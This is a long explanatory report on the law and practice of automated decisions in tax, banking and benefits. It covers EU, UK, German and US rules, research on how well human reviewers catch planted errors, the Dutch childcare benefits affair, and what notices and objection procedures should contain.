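The UK inherited Article 22 when it left the EU and has since replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules took effect in February 2026 and allow significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, as long as the operator tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions, close to the old ones, remain for decisions based on sensitive data.

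A British bank that wants software to close accounts no longer has to show that automation is necessary for a contract, required or authorised by law, or covered by explicit consent. It still needs a lawful basis for using the data. The Act created a new basis, "recognised legitimate interests", which covers preventing crime, but operators can't use it for significant decisions made solely by software. A bank that automates fraud decisions must therefore rely on another basis, such as its ordinary legitimate interests, which it must weigh against the customer's interests.

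The greatest difference for the customer is that the EU rule requires the bank to have an exception before its software may decide, while the British rule lets the software decide and leaves the customer to ask if she wants a person to look at her case.

### Where German law requires an official

German administrative law adds a condition unrelated to personal data. Under section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may issue a fully automated administrative act only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. This is because an authority with discretion must consider the individual case. If it used software to apply the same formula to everyone, it would fail to exercise that discretion, even if the formula were sensible.

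The section doesn't govern assessments under the Fiscal Code, which has its own provision on automation, but a tax office that has discretion must still exercise it. Lawmakers can make more decisions suitable for software by removing that discretion. Section 152 of the Fiscal Code used to leave late-filing surcharges to the office's discretion. Since a reform in 2016, the surcharge has generally been mandatory for an income tax return that arrives more than 14 months after the end of the tax year, and a formula sets the amount, so software can apply the rule without an official. The surcharge is 0.25% of the tax still owed for each month of delay, with a minimum of €25 a month.

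When a parliament removes discretion so that software can make a decision, the law treats different cases the same way. A taxpayer who filed late because she was in hospital now has to get the deadline extended to avoid the charge, whereas an official with discretion could have waived it. An operator should therefore check whether the law currently leaves discretion, and a parliament should ask what that discretion was for before abolishing it.

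### What the AI Act exempts

The EU's AI Act imposes duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight on "high-risk" systems. Point 5(b) of its Annex III covers AI that assesses people's creditworthiness but excludes AI for detecting financial fraud. An ordinary card-fraud model is therefore not high-risk under this point.

The Commission interprets the exclusion narrowly in its draft guidelines, according to DLA Piper (2026). Detecting fraud must be the system's main intended purpose, so a bank can't exempt a credit-scoring model by adding a fraud warning. The exclusion also doesn't cover checks for money laundering, though these often fall outside point 5(b) anyway because they don't assess creditworthiness. The law firm William Fry points out that life and health insurers have no such exclusion for their risk assessment and pricing systems. An insurer could keep its fraud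 detection out of the high-risk category only if it were a separate system with its own purpose.

Tax authorities also have an exemption. Annex III lists several law enforcement uses of AI as high-risk, but under recital 59 these do not include systems meant for tax and customs authorities' administrative proceedings. But point 5(a), which covers AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits, has no exclusion for fraud detection. A learned model that suspends unemployment benefits on suspicion of fraud would therefore probably be high-risk, while one that blocks a card payment is not.

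Much of the software used in tax assessment falls outside the Act, which doesn't count systems that only carry out rules written by people as AI. Its duties therefore don't apply to the written rules behind a German assessment, however many people a faulty rule might affect. Annex III doesn't list algorithmic trading, even when the algorithm is learned.

According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk under the AI Act, because it doesn't change what the system is for. It can, however, determine whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies. If a benefits agency had a competent official decide every suspension, those decisions could fall outside Article 22, but the agency would still have to meet all the AI Act's duties for the model that flagged the cases.

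Those duties do not yet apply to the systems in Annex III. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 delayed their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### The case for wide automation

People who favour wide automation argue first that review harms people by making them wait. Someone whose return is correct gains nothing from an official's approval, but if review is the default, she waits behind people whose returns contain errors. Automation also frees officials for cases that need them. A tax office that spends ten minutes on each of 100,000 simple returns uses more than 16,000 hours that it could have spent on complicated returns or on taxpayers who phone for help.

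Supporters of automated decisions also appeal to equal treatment. Two officials may judge the same travel claim differently, and the same official may judge it differently at another time of day. In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe an insurance company whose executives expected two underwriters pricing the same case to differ by about 10%, but the median difference was 55%. Software gives the same answer to the same facts, and anyone with access to a written rule can test it on thousands of invented cases, which no one can do with an official's impressions.

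In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq argues that a human decision is an unreliable way to give people accuracy, fairness and reasons. He would instead give them a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. On this view, operators would often do more good by spending money on testing the system than on reviewing individual cases.

### The case for a human decision

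Supporters of a right to a human decision answer that accuracy isn't all that matters. When the European Commission proposed a forerunner of Article 22 in 1990, it cited people's interest in taking part in decisions important to them. It feared that powerful institutions would judge people by their "data shadow", leaving them no way to influence the outcome. A correct decision can still wrong someone in this sense if nobody was prepared to listen to her first.

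A form has fields only for the facts its designers expected. A woman who missed a deadline because she was caring for her dying father can explain that to an official, who may accept it as a good reason even though no rule mentions it. Software treats her like everyone else who was late. Supporters of automation regard this as consistency, but she experiences it as a refusal to look at her case.

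Officials' inconsistency is a strong reason not to have people recalculate routine tax bills, where the law allows only one right answer and human review mostly adds delay and random variation. It is a weaker reason to forgo review where the law requires a judgement about someone's intentions or circumstances, because perfect consistency would mean ignoring facts that should affect the outcome.

A right to human review on request is probably a reasonable compromise for small, reversible decisions. For serious decisions, its value depends on whether the affected person can use it. A review before software stops a claimant's benefits requires nothing from her. If review comes only on request, she has to understand the letter, find the right office and persuade someone to reopen the case, all while she has no income.

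## What a human reviewer catches and misses

Reviewing a decision before it takes effect spares the claimant from having to object only if the reviewer notices the mistake. In two experiments from 2026, reviewers missed more than half of the errors researchers had planted. Reviewers do better when errors are common or when something has just gone visibly wrong, but both conditions are rare in a system that is usually right.

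### How many planted errors reviewers find

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers write short Python functions with an AI coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake that the automatic checks did not detect. The programmers knew these checks covered only basic functionality, and they could read the code, run their own tests or question the agent. They fixed 28 of 71 hidden mistakes, or 39%.

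Programmers seldom realized they had missed a mistake. In 34 of the 43 cases where they handed in faulty code, they rated their confidence in it at 4 or 5 out of 5. The share of mistakes they fixed ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so little can be inferred about any particular kind of error from an average catch rate. They spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the mistake and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though some of the extra time probably went into the repair.

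In another third of the tasks, the agent's mistake made the checks fail visibly. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came right after one of these failures, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The samples are small, but they suggest that a reviewer's alertness can fade after a single uneventful case.

*EduPanel* (2026) tested how well experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and disagreed with 10% of the correct ratings. At these rates, a reviewer who checks 1,000 decisions, ten of which are wrong, would catch about four errors and object to 99 correct decisions.

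If her objection settles the case, review reduces the number of wrong decisions only when

q × s > (1 − q) × f

where q is again the share of decisions that are wrong, s is the share of those she catches, and f is the share of correct decisions she spoils. With s at 44% and f at 10%, q must be above 18.5%. Even the returns that the risk filter selected in the earlier example had an error rate of only 6%. An operator can avoid much of this damage by sending her objections to a colleague for a second look, at the cost of more staff time.

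### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output and disregard information that contradicts it. A reviewer makes a commission error when she adopts a wrong recommendation, and an omission error when she overlooks a problem because the system didn't flag it. A tax official who reads only the entries marked by the risk filter is exposed to omission errors.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

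Advice can also shift a reviewer's judgement part of the way. Researchers measure this as the weight of advice:

(F − I) / (A − I)

where I is her initial estimate, A is the advice and F is her final answer. Suppose an official would allow €1,000 of travel costs, the software proposes €2,000, and she settles on €1,500. The weight is 0.5. If her own figure was right, she has removed only half of the software's error, although the file shows that she corrected it.

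Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate. The AI's estimates improved their performance overall and influenced their final answers almost as much as their own first estimates did. But in about 7% of cases, wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct answer. A time limit on half of the images did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger because the experts relied more on the AI.

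*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online crowd workers with no stake in the task, and the evidence for automation bias was much weaker among experts doing their usual kind of work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also notes that controlled studies mostly use artificial tasks. The percentages above therefore give a tax office or bank a reason to test its own reviewers, but they are a poor forecast of what those tests would find.

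Reviewers can also trust good advice too little. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* describes a 2023 experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues in which 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants for a job or loan. Some decided alone, while others had advice either from a model that ignored gender and nationality or from one that used both and favoured men and Germans.

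The professionals knew which model they had, and they followed the discriminatory one as readily as the fair one. Even when a model rated one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. The discriminatory model still biased their choices against women and Italians, and professionals with the fair model sometimes overrode it in favour of the kinds of applicant they preferred. Human reviewers can therefore fail to correct a system's bias and can also introduce their own.

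### Rare errors and short reviews

People looking for something rare tend to miss it, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and healthy ones. When only 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51% of those images.

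Adding reviewers and taking a majority vote did not help. If each reviewer catches an error with probability p, and they judge independently, the majority of three catches it with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

which is lower than p whenever p is below one half. With p at 49%, the majority catches about 48.5%. If any one of the three could stop the case, they would catch about 87%, but they would also stop many more correct decisions. The gain would be smaller in practice, because reviewers who see the same stream of cases tend to miss the same ones.

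A reviewer with a heavy caseload cannot check every decision thoroughly. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave workshop participants 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, which left less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline marks, or on the kinds of answer the AI tended to mark wrongly.

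### Green's argument and "humanwashing"

In 2022, the policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If they cannot, the policies fail to catch errors and also let an agency use the promise of oversight to justify adopting a flawed system, then blame the official who approved its output. Green would instead require the agency to show in advance that the algorithm suits the task and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight.

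Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, criticise the phrase "human in the loop", comparing its use to greenwashing because it makes a system sound safe without disclosing what the person does. A remotely controlled vehicle does have a loop, since information flows from the sensors to the operator and her commands flow back, but a typical decision system issues an outcome without requiring any feedback. They recommend asking what effect the person has on the decisions and what evidence there is for it.

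A review of more than a hundred studies by Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, with the losses in decision tasks. Adding a person reduced performance when the AI was better than people, but the combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI. Reviewers are therefore most useful for decisions they could make better than the software, which probably excludes routine tax bills.

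Green gives strong evidence against rules that simply require a person to be present, but doesn't show that every reviewer is useless. In Michigan's MiDAS system, the error rate was much lower, though still unacceptable, when staff took part in fraud findings.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

For years, the Dutch tax administration wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay their childcare benefits, often tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Officials made the decisions on the claims that the administration's risk model selected, although people often describe the affair as a case of an algorithm deciding without human control.

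From April 2013 to November 2019, the machine-learning model scored new and changed claims for childcare and rent benefits each month. The claims with the highest scores went to officials, who asked for documents and checked whether the claims met the legal conditions. The model made no decisions about entitlement, according to a letter to parliament from the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021), the junior finance minister.

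Until October 2019, officials applied those conditions strictly. If a parent had left a small part of her own contribution unpaid, they could treat the entire claim as unjustified, then stop the benefit or reclaim it. A parent who had received €10,000 and failed to pay €200 of her own share might owe the full €10,000. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, had upheld this reading of the law for years.

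Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that the officials also received no explanation of why a claim had scored highly. The model used nationality as an indicator, which the Dutch data protection authority found unlawful and discriminatory. Some officials' conclusions became training examples of correct and incorrect claims, so their harshness could carry over into the model's scores.

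A government study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), examined whether officials treated claims selected by the model more harshly than other claims. In a sample of 600 selected childcare claims, officials had written to 448 parents for information. They received no reply or an incomplete one in 221 of those cases, and sent a reminder in only 71 of the 221. In a comparison group of claims selected for the size of the benefit, they sent reminders in 14 of 197 such cases. The study found no sign of harsher treatment after selection by the model, but it did not assess whether individual decisions were right.

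The model influenced which parents had to go through the procedure, but the law and the officials' practice made that procedure harsh. Parents also entered it by other routes, for example through a fraud team that investigated childcare providers and their customers without using the model. An extra reviewer who had to apply the same all-or-nothing rule would have made little difference, because the decision would have been correct under that rule.

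Objections did not make up for this. The model selected almost 93,000 claims, and officials reduced or stopped 60 to 70% of them. People filed 3,700 objections, about one for every 15 to 18 claims reduced or stopped.

### The Amsterdam rulings on dismissed drivers

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided several cases brought by drivers against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had dismissed some of the drivers for alleged fraud by deactivating their accounts. It argued that its software only flagged possible fraud and that specialised staff examined the flags and made the decisions. Uber therefore claimed that the dismissals were not based solely on automated processing and that Article 22 of the GDPR did not apply. A lower court had accepted this argument in 2021.

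The appeal judges concluded that the human role was little more than symbolic, because Uber had failed to show that its staff really influenced decisions to dismiss drivers. It had not established what qualifications and knowledge the staff had, or that they had spoken to the drivers first. A driver accused of manipulating his trips might have an innocent explanation, such as a faulty phone, that nobody could find in the company's data.

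The Dutch benefits officials asked for documents and made their own decisions under a harsh rule, whereas Uber could not show that its staff had done more than confirm what the software indicated. In such a dispute, an operator needs records of what its reviewers read and whom they contacted, because a statement that two employees agreed does not show that either examined the evidence.

### What a reviewer needs

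Faas and colleagues adopt four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues. An overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over her own actions (which exhaustion can weaken) and the motivation to do the job properly. The Dutch officials didn't know enough, and the strict reading of the law limited their power. Professionals interviewed after the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues saw their role as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines, so formal authority to overrule the software may not be enough.

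The reviewer also needs information that does not come from the system she is checking. Baum and Laux distinguish a person who forms her own judgement alongside the software from one whose judgement depends on what the software shows her. Both may have to approve the decision, but only the first provides an independent check. An operator can preserve some independence by having reviewers record their own answer before they see the software's, at least for a sample of cases. Someone who approves their own order, as the Citigroup trader did when overriding warnings in 2022, provides no second judgement.

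Helping reviewers find evidence looks more promising than explaining the software's reasoning to them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant that supplied citations to people reviewing requests for default judgments, which courts issue when a defendant doesn't respond. Reviewers' accuracy rose by 6.0%, and they spent over 25% less time on each legal requirement.

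### When a reviewer does better than a notice

A human reviewer is more useful than a notice when a wrong decision does harm before anyone can deal with an objection. Suppose an agency orders 1,000 benefit suspensions, of which 100 are wrong. A wrong suspension costs the claimant €1,000 if nobody corrects it, and €400 if she objects successfully after weeks without money. If 30% of the wrongly suspended claimants object successfully, a notice alone leaves €82,000 of harm. A reviewer who catches 40 of the errors before the suspensions take effect reduces this to about €49,000, assuming 30% of the remaining claimants still object successfully. A better notice without a reviewer would achieve the same result only if 85% of the wrongly suspended claimants objected successfully.

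Suppose the 100 errors are in tax refunds, and each costs the taxpayer €300 if uncorrected but only €20 if she objects successfully. With the same catch rate, a notice could keep losses as low as the reviewer does if 61% of the affected taxpayers objected successfully. That rate is still hard to reach, but a clear letter and a simple form might get close, and the office would save the cost of 1,000 reviews.

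A reviewer has a fair chance of catching an error that can be found by comparing the decision with documents in the file. If only the affected person knows the answer, as with the bicycle purchase, it is better to ask her. A reviewer can also find errors in the recipient's favour, which objections rarely reveal.

These comparisons assume that the reviewer catches 40% of errors. If she catches only 10%, or changes many correct decisions to wrong ones, the operator may do better to spend the money on notices and a faster objection procedure. The operator therefore has to measure how many errors she catches.

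### Seeding known errors into the queue

An operator can measure what share of errors a reviewer catches by adding cases with known errors to her queue. It might take a closed tax file, change one figure and present it as a new case. The reviewer knows that some cases are tests but not which ones, and the system intercepts each test case before it can produce a real bill or suspension. The operator also needs test cases that look odd but are correct, to find out how many correct decisions she overturns.

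The planted errors should resemble those the software makes. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) used drafts with a single wrong figure, such as one from an earlier period, one from another company or one with two digits swapped. The reviewers were AI models, so the catch rates don't carry over to people, but the experiment shows that an operator can also record what reviewers look up. In one analysis, every review that looked up a line exposing the wrong figure fixed it, so the misses came from not looking. If human reviewers also miss errors because they never open the document that would expose them, they probably need more time or fewer cases. If they open the right document and still miss the error, training is more likely to help.

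If reviewers catch 40 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate is plausibly between 30% and 50%. With 25 planted errors, the range would be about twice as wide. A team that handles 200 real cases a day could add ten planted errors a day and reach 100 in two working weeks.

The tests will also change the reviewers' behaviour. If two of the 200 real cases are wrong, adding ten planted errors raises the share of wrong cases from 1% to almost 6%, which should make reviewers more alert. Epping and colleagues tested this with 290 people on a platform for labelling medical images. A third of the images had known answers, and participants got feedback after each of these. When the share of cancerous cells among the known images rose from 20% to 50%, participants missed fewer cancerous cells among the other images but raised more false alarms. An operator that runs tests for two weeks and then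 stops should expect its reviewers to catch fewer errors afterwards, whereas permanent testing may help keep them alert.

Testing should also continue because a reviewer's catch rate in her first month may be a poor guide to her rate in her second year. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) shows mathematically that experiments on separate decisions can misjudge an algorithm's effect if people come to trust it more, or to ignore its warnings, as they use it. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. Planted errors can supply some of that data within days, while real mistakes may take months to surface.

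Reviewers can catch only the errors that reach them, as *Beyond accuracy* (2026) notes of AI in public services. In the earlier example, the risk filter selected 600 of 1,000 wrong returns. If reviewers catch 40% of those, the filter and reviewers together catch 240 of the 1,000, or 24%. The operator should therefore insert some test cases before the filter as well as directly into the reviewers' queue.

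Seeding works only where the operator knows the right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that people may disagree about what the unbiased outcome would have been on questions such as fairness in hiring, which makes it hard to prove that a system unduly influenced the reviewer. In such cases, an operator can submit pairs of files that differ only in a name or nationality and check whether reviewers treat them differently. Consistent answers would not show that the rule itself is fair, since the Dutch officials could have treated every parent alike and still reclaimed €10,000 over a missing €200.

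## Telling the affected person and correcting single errors

Reviewers in the 2026 experiments missed more than half of the planted errors, and many notify-only decisions never reach a reviewer. The affected person then has to find the mistake, usually from a letter, a text message or a single word on a card terminal. Whether she can get it corrected depends on what the message contains and how the operator handles her reply.

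### What a usable notice contains

A person can act on a notice without outside help only if it gives her six things:

- the decision, with the amount or service it affects
- the data and the rule behind it
- the date it takes effect
- how to object, and where to send the objection
- the last day for objecting
- a person she can reach who is able to open her file

Including the data and the rule in the notice helps most in getting errors corrected, because people can't dispute a fact they don't know the software used. Suppose a benefit claimant's former employer reported her final holiday pay a month late. If the agency stops her payments with a letter that gives only "information did not match our records" as the reason, she has to guess what was wrong. If the agency instead names the employer, the €640 and the date, and asks for a final payslip if the money was for earlier work, she can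 answer in an afternoon.

A German tax assessment must name the remedy, the office and the time limit for objecting. If this information is missing or wrong, the taxpayer has a year to object instead of a month. The duty to give reasons is weaker, because the Fiscal Code excuses tax offices from giving them for automated assessments unless the circumstances of the case call for them. In practice, the notice usually lists the points on which the office departed from the return. If missing reasons caused a taxpayer to miss the deadline, the law treats the taxpayer as not at fault. Automated notices may also omit an official's name and signature.

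The notice normally gives the deadline as a period, so the taxpayer has to work out the date, although the software that calculates her tax could also print it. If the office posts an assessment on Monday 2 November 2026, it counts as delivered on the fourth day after posting, 6 November. The one-month period then ends on Sunday 6 December, so she has until Monday 7 December.

EU payment law requires a bank that refuses a payment to tell the customer. Where possible, the bank must also give the reason and explain how to correct any factual mistake behind the refusal, unless another law forbids it. A terminal that shows only "declined" tells the customer about the refusal, and a message in the banking app can give the reason and the correction procedure a few seconds later.

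The table compares four notices with the list. Banks differ, so the last two columns describe common practice and not a rule.

| | German tax assessment | US math error notice under the old rules | Declined card | Frozen account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, though sometimes only after a payment fails |
| Data and rule | The figures, and usually any departure from the return | Often a general description | Rarely | Often withheld |
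| Date of effect | Yes | Yes | At once | Start date, but seldom an end date |
| How to object | Yes | Sometimes missing | By ringing the bank | Through the complaints procedure |
| Last day | As a period | Sometimes missing | None given | None given |
| Person to contact | The office, not always an official | A general telephone line | The number on the card | A general telephone line |

### The IRS MATH Act

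The IRS typically sends several million math error notices a year, according to the National Taxpayer Advocate's *A Win for Taxpayers* (2025). The Advocate heads an independent office that represents taxpayers within the IRS. Each notice starts a 60-day period in which the taxpayer can have the extra tax cancelled just by asking. The law already required the notices to explain the alleged error, but the IRS interpreted this requirement loosely. Some notices listed several possible errors without indicating which one applied. Others left out the 60-day limit, including millions sent in 2021, and the IRS had to send follow-up letters that gave the people affected that year a new 60 days.

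The House of Representatives' tax committee was concerned that taxpayers who never learned of this right often lost their chance to challenge the IRS in the Tax Court, according to IBFD's *IRS Math Error Letters to Show Calculations and 60-Day Abatement Deadline*. Congress responded with the Internal Revenue Service Math and Taxpayer Help Act, or MATH Act. The president signed it on 1 December 2025 and it took effect on 1 December 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *IRS Math and Taxpayer Help Act Aims to Modernize IRS Error Notices* (2025). Wilson's *New Law Brings Transparency to "Math Error" Notices* (2026) gives the same start date.

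A notice must now identify the line of the return with the alleged error, explain the error and the reason for the change, and give the exact date by which the taxpayer must request cancellation. That date must appear in bold at the top of the front page, according to Kiplinger's *IRS Says You Made a Tax Return Mistake?*, and the IRS may no longer list several possible errors instead of identifying the actual one.

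The National Taxpayer Advocate illustrates the change with a tax credit for people who had not received their full pandemic relief payment. An old notice might have told the taxpayer only, "There is an error in your Recovery Rebate Credit". A new one would have to explain that the IRS changed line 30 because, according to its records, she had already received the full amount. If she never received the payment, she would know to dispute that record.

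The Act also sets up a pilot in which the IRS sends these notices by certified or registered mail. This matters because the 60 days run from the day the IRS sends the notice, so a taxpayer who has moved can lose her right without seeing the letter.

Of the items listed above, the new notice is weakest on giving the taxpayer a person to contact. Kiplinger mentions an automated hotline for ordering account transcripts, which helps a taxpayer check the agency's records but can't change her assessment. Under the Act, the IRS still assesses the tax first and hears the taxpayer afterwards.

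### What counts as an explanation

In Europe, a person can ask for more than the notice contains. The GDPR entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision covered by Article 22. The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit reference agency Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing insufficient. Her credit score was in fact good (*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR*, 2025), so she had good reason to ask what had gone wrong. An Austrian court found that the agency had failed to give her meaningful information. The court responsible for enforcing that decision then asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to do in practice.

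According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. The explanation must be "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible", according to the judgment as quoted by the data protection blog datenschutz notizen. Disclosing the algorithm is not enough. The judges suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how much different data would have changed the result.

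An operator can produce such an explanation by changing one input at a time and running the decision again. Suppose a bank's model scored the €900 bicycle order at 0.98, which led to a refusal. If the same order at €300 scores 0.81, which would have led to an identity check, the bank can tell the customer that the amount was decisive. This is true only if everything else stays the same, since a €900 payment to a shop she had used before might have gone through. If the decision came from a written rule, the operator can describe the condition that her case met.

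The operator has to store the inputs and the version of the model or rule with each decision, because the explanation must cover what the operator actually applied. If a bank retrains its model every month and explains an old refusal by rerunning the payment on the current version, it may give the customer a reason that had nothing to do with the refusal.

Companies often answer that their methods are trade secrets. The court did not accept this as a reason for withholding everything. The company must give the allegedly secret information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. National law can't contain a general rule denying access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. Austria had such a rule, and 12 days after the judgment its data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the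 trade body for financial service providers to make companies aware of the ruling.

Fraud screening raises a problem that credit scoring mostly doesn't, because the person who learns that a €300 payment would have gone through may be a thief. A bank can reasonably withhold the threshold and say only that the amount was unusual and that the customer had not used the shop before. The ruling applies only to decisions under Article 22, so it probably covers an automated freeze of the account a customer relies on for living expenses, but not a single declined payment. Customers also have to ask for the explanation, so the ruling does little for those who receive a vague notice and don't follow up.

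### When a bank may not give the reason

Money laundering law sometimes forbids a bank to explain a freeze. In the EU, a bank may not tell a customer that it has reported her to the authorities, or that the authorities are or may be examining her transactions. US law bars banks from telling anyone involved in a transaction that they have reported it as suspicious. In the UK, bank staff commit an offence if they disclose a report and the disclosure is likely to prejudice an investigation. These rules are meant to keep criminals from learning that they are being investigated and then moving the money or destroying records.

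These rules also apply to people whom a screening rule has flagged by mistake. The student who collects rent from three flatmates and pays the landlord in cash could clear up the suspicion in one sentence, but she doesn't know what she is suspected of. In the UK, a bank that has reported its suspicion can ask the National Crime Agency for consent to release the money. The agency has seven working days to respond. If it refuses, the money stays frozen for up to another 31 days, and a court can extend this by up to 186 more.

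The law requires secrecy only about the report and the investigation, but many customers are told less than it allows. A bank can normally tell the student that it has restricted her account and since when, which payments still work, which documents it needs and how to complain. It can also ask where her money comes from, as it may ask any customer. If it has blocked a card only because it fears that a thief is using it, it usually has nothing to hide from the cardholder. Staff who are unsure what they may disclose may find it safest to say nothing, so the bank should write these messages in advance instead of leaving them to whoever answers the phone.

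For contracts made since 28 April 2026, UK payment firms must generally give 90 days' notice and a specific reason before closing an account, with exceptions for suspected serious crime and for cases where giving the reason would be unlawful. The rules therefore help a customer least when the bank wrongly suspects her of such a crime. Her best remedy may be an outside body that can see evidence the bank withholds from her. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles customers' disputes with British financial firms, can accept a bank's evidence in confidence. The Court of Justice chose much the same solution for trade secrets.

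### From the objection to the second decision

In most systems, the operator does nothing about an error until the affected person acts. A German taxpayer, for example, files an objection with the tax office that issued the assessment. Objecting is free and requires no special form, and she should give reasons but doesn't have to. Time limits are far shorter in trading, where a firm that wants a US exchange to cancel a clearly erroneous trade generally has to ask within 30 minutes.

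Some mistakes can still be corrected after the deadline. If the nurse in Stuttgart notices only a year later that her employer reported €2,000 too much, she is too late to object. But section 175b of the Fiscal Code still requires the tax office to amend an assessment if third-party data that counted as the taxpayer's own statements were wrong to her disadvantage. This shifts some of the risk of automated reporting back to the tax office, which can no longer refuse a correction because she failed to check the data.

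Lohnsteuerhilfe Bayern's *Fehler in der Steuererklärung gemacht?* explains that a taxpayer who discovers that her return was wrong or incomplete must tell the tax office if the mistake cost the office money. If she doesn't, she may be accused of tax evasion. She doesn't have to report a mistake that cost her money.

German tax law generally puts the burden of proof on the authority for facts that increase the tax and on the taxpayer for facts that reduce it. If the nurse objects, she would have to support her commuting distance, while the office would have to support any income it added. When a customer denies making a card payment, both EU and US law put the burden on the bank, and under EU law a record that someone used the card is not necessarily enough. Bank of America's fraud filter in effect reversed this burden, since one indicator was enough to reject the cardholder's report.

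In Germany, objecting to a tax assessment doesn't normally suspend payment. The taxpayer has to request suspension separately, and the office should grant it if there are serious doubts about the assessment or if paying would cause undue hardship. If she loses the objection, she owes interest on the suspended amount. Someone with €200 in savings and a wrong bill for €2,000 can object in time and still face collection because she didn't know about the second request. A notice that explains how to object should explain how to suspend payment in the same paragraph. A US taxpayer who disputes a math error notice in time faces less risk of collection, because the IRS must cancel the assessment.

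A second look is most useful when it uses information the first decision lacked. After an objection, a German tax office must re-examine the whole case, and the taxpayer can submit new evidence. The office may raise the tax, but it must warn the taxpayer first, and she can then withdraw the objection. But the official may compare the return with the same wrong data. If the employer's report still shows €2,000 too much, the official will see a match and reject the objection. Asking the employer for the payroll record would settle the question.

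New evidence can also fail to reach the person who decides. Kerry Thornhill raised this risk about the IRS pilot in which an AI agent summarises taxpayers' replies. In her note for Contestability, she adds that FedScoop's report on the pilot leaves open whether the IRS keeps the summaries, the pages they summarise and the version of the tool, and how it would detect an omission. Without those records, a taxpayer who objects a second time can't show that the first official never saw evidence she sent, such as a letter from her employer.

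### What the German figures count

German tax offices received 5.9 million objections in 2024, down 40.4% from 9.9 million in 2023, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Germany Sees 40% Decrease in Tax Assessment Objections* (2025). The peak came from a property tax reform that required the authorities to revalue land and buildings nationwide. Income tax contributed little to it. In North Rhine-Westphalia, the most populous state, objections to income tax assessments did not rise significantly over the same period, according to Landtag Nordrhein-Westfalen's *Drucksache 18/9833* (2024).

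Lohnsteuerhilfe Bayern, an association that helps employees with their tax returns, reports that offices changed 2.8 million assessments after objections in 2024, a success rate of 68%. This rate is based on the roughly 4.1 million objections that offices settled that year. The changed assessments equal 47% of the 5.9 million objections received, but many of those were still waiting for an answer.

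The success rate is also not an error rate. Detailed figures for 2021 are in the Bundesministerium der Finanzen's *Statistik über die Einspruchsbearbeitung in den Finanzämtern im Jahr 2021* (2022):

| How offices settled objections in 2021 | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Granted | 1,891,548 | 63.4% |
| Withdrawn by the taxpayer | 591,158 | 19.8% |
| Formal decision on the objection | 471,122 | 15.8% |
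| Partial decision or other outcome | 28,531 | 1.0% |

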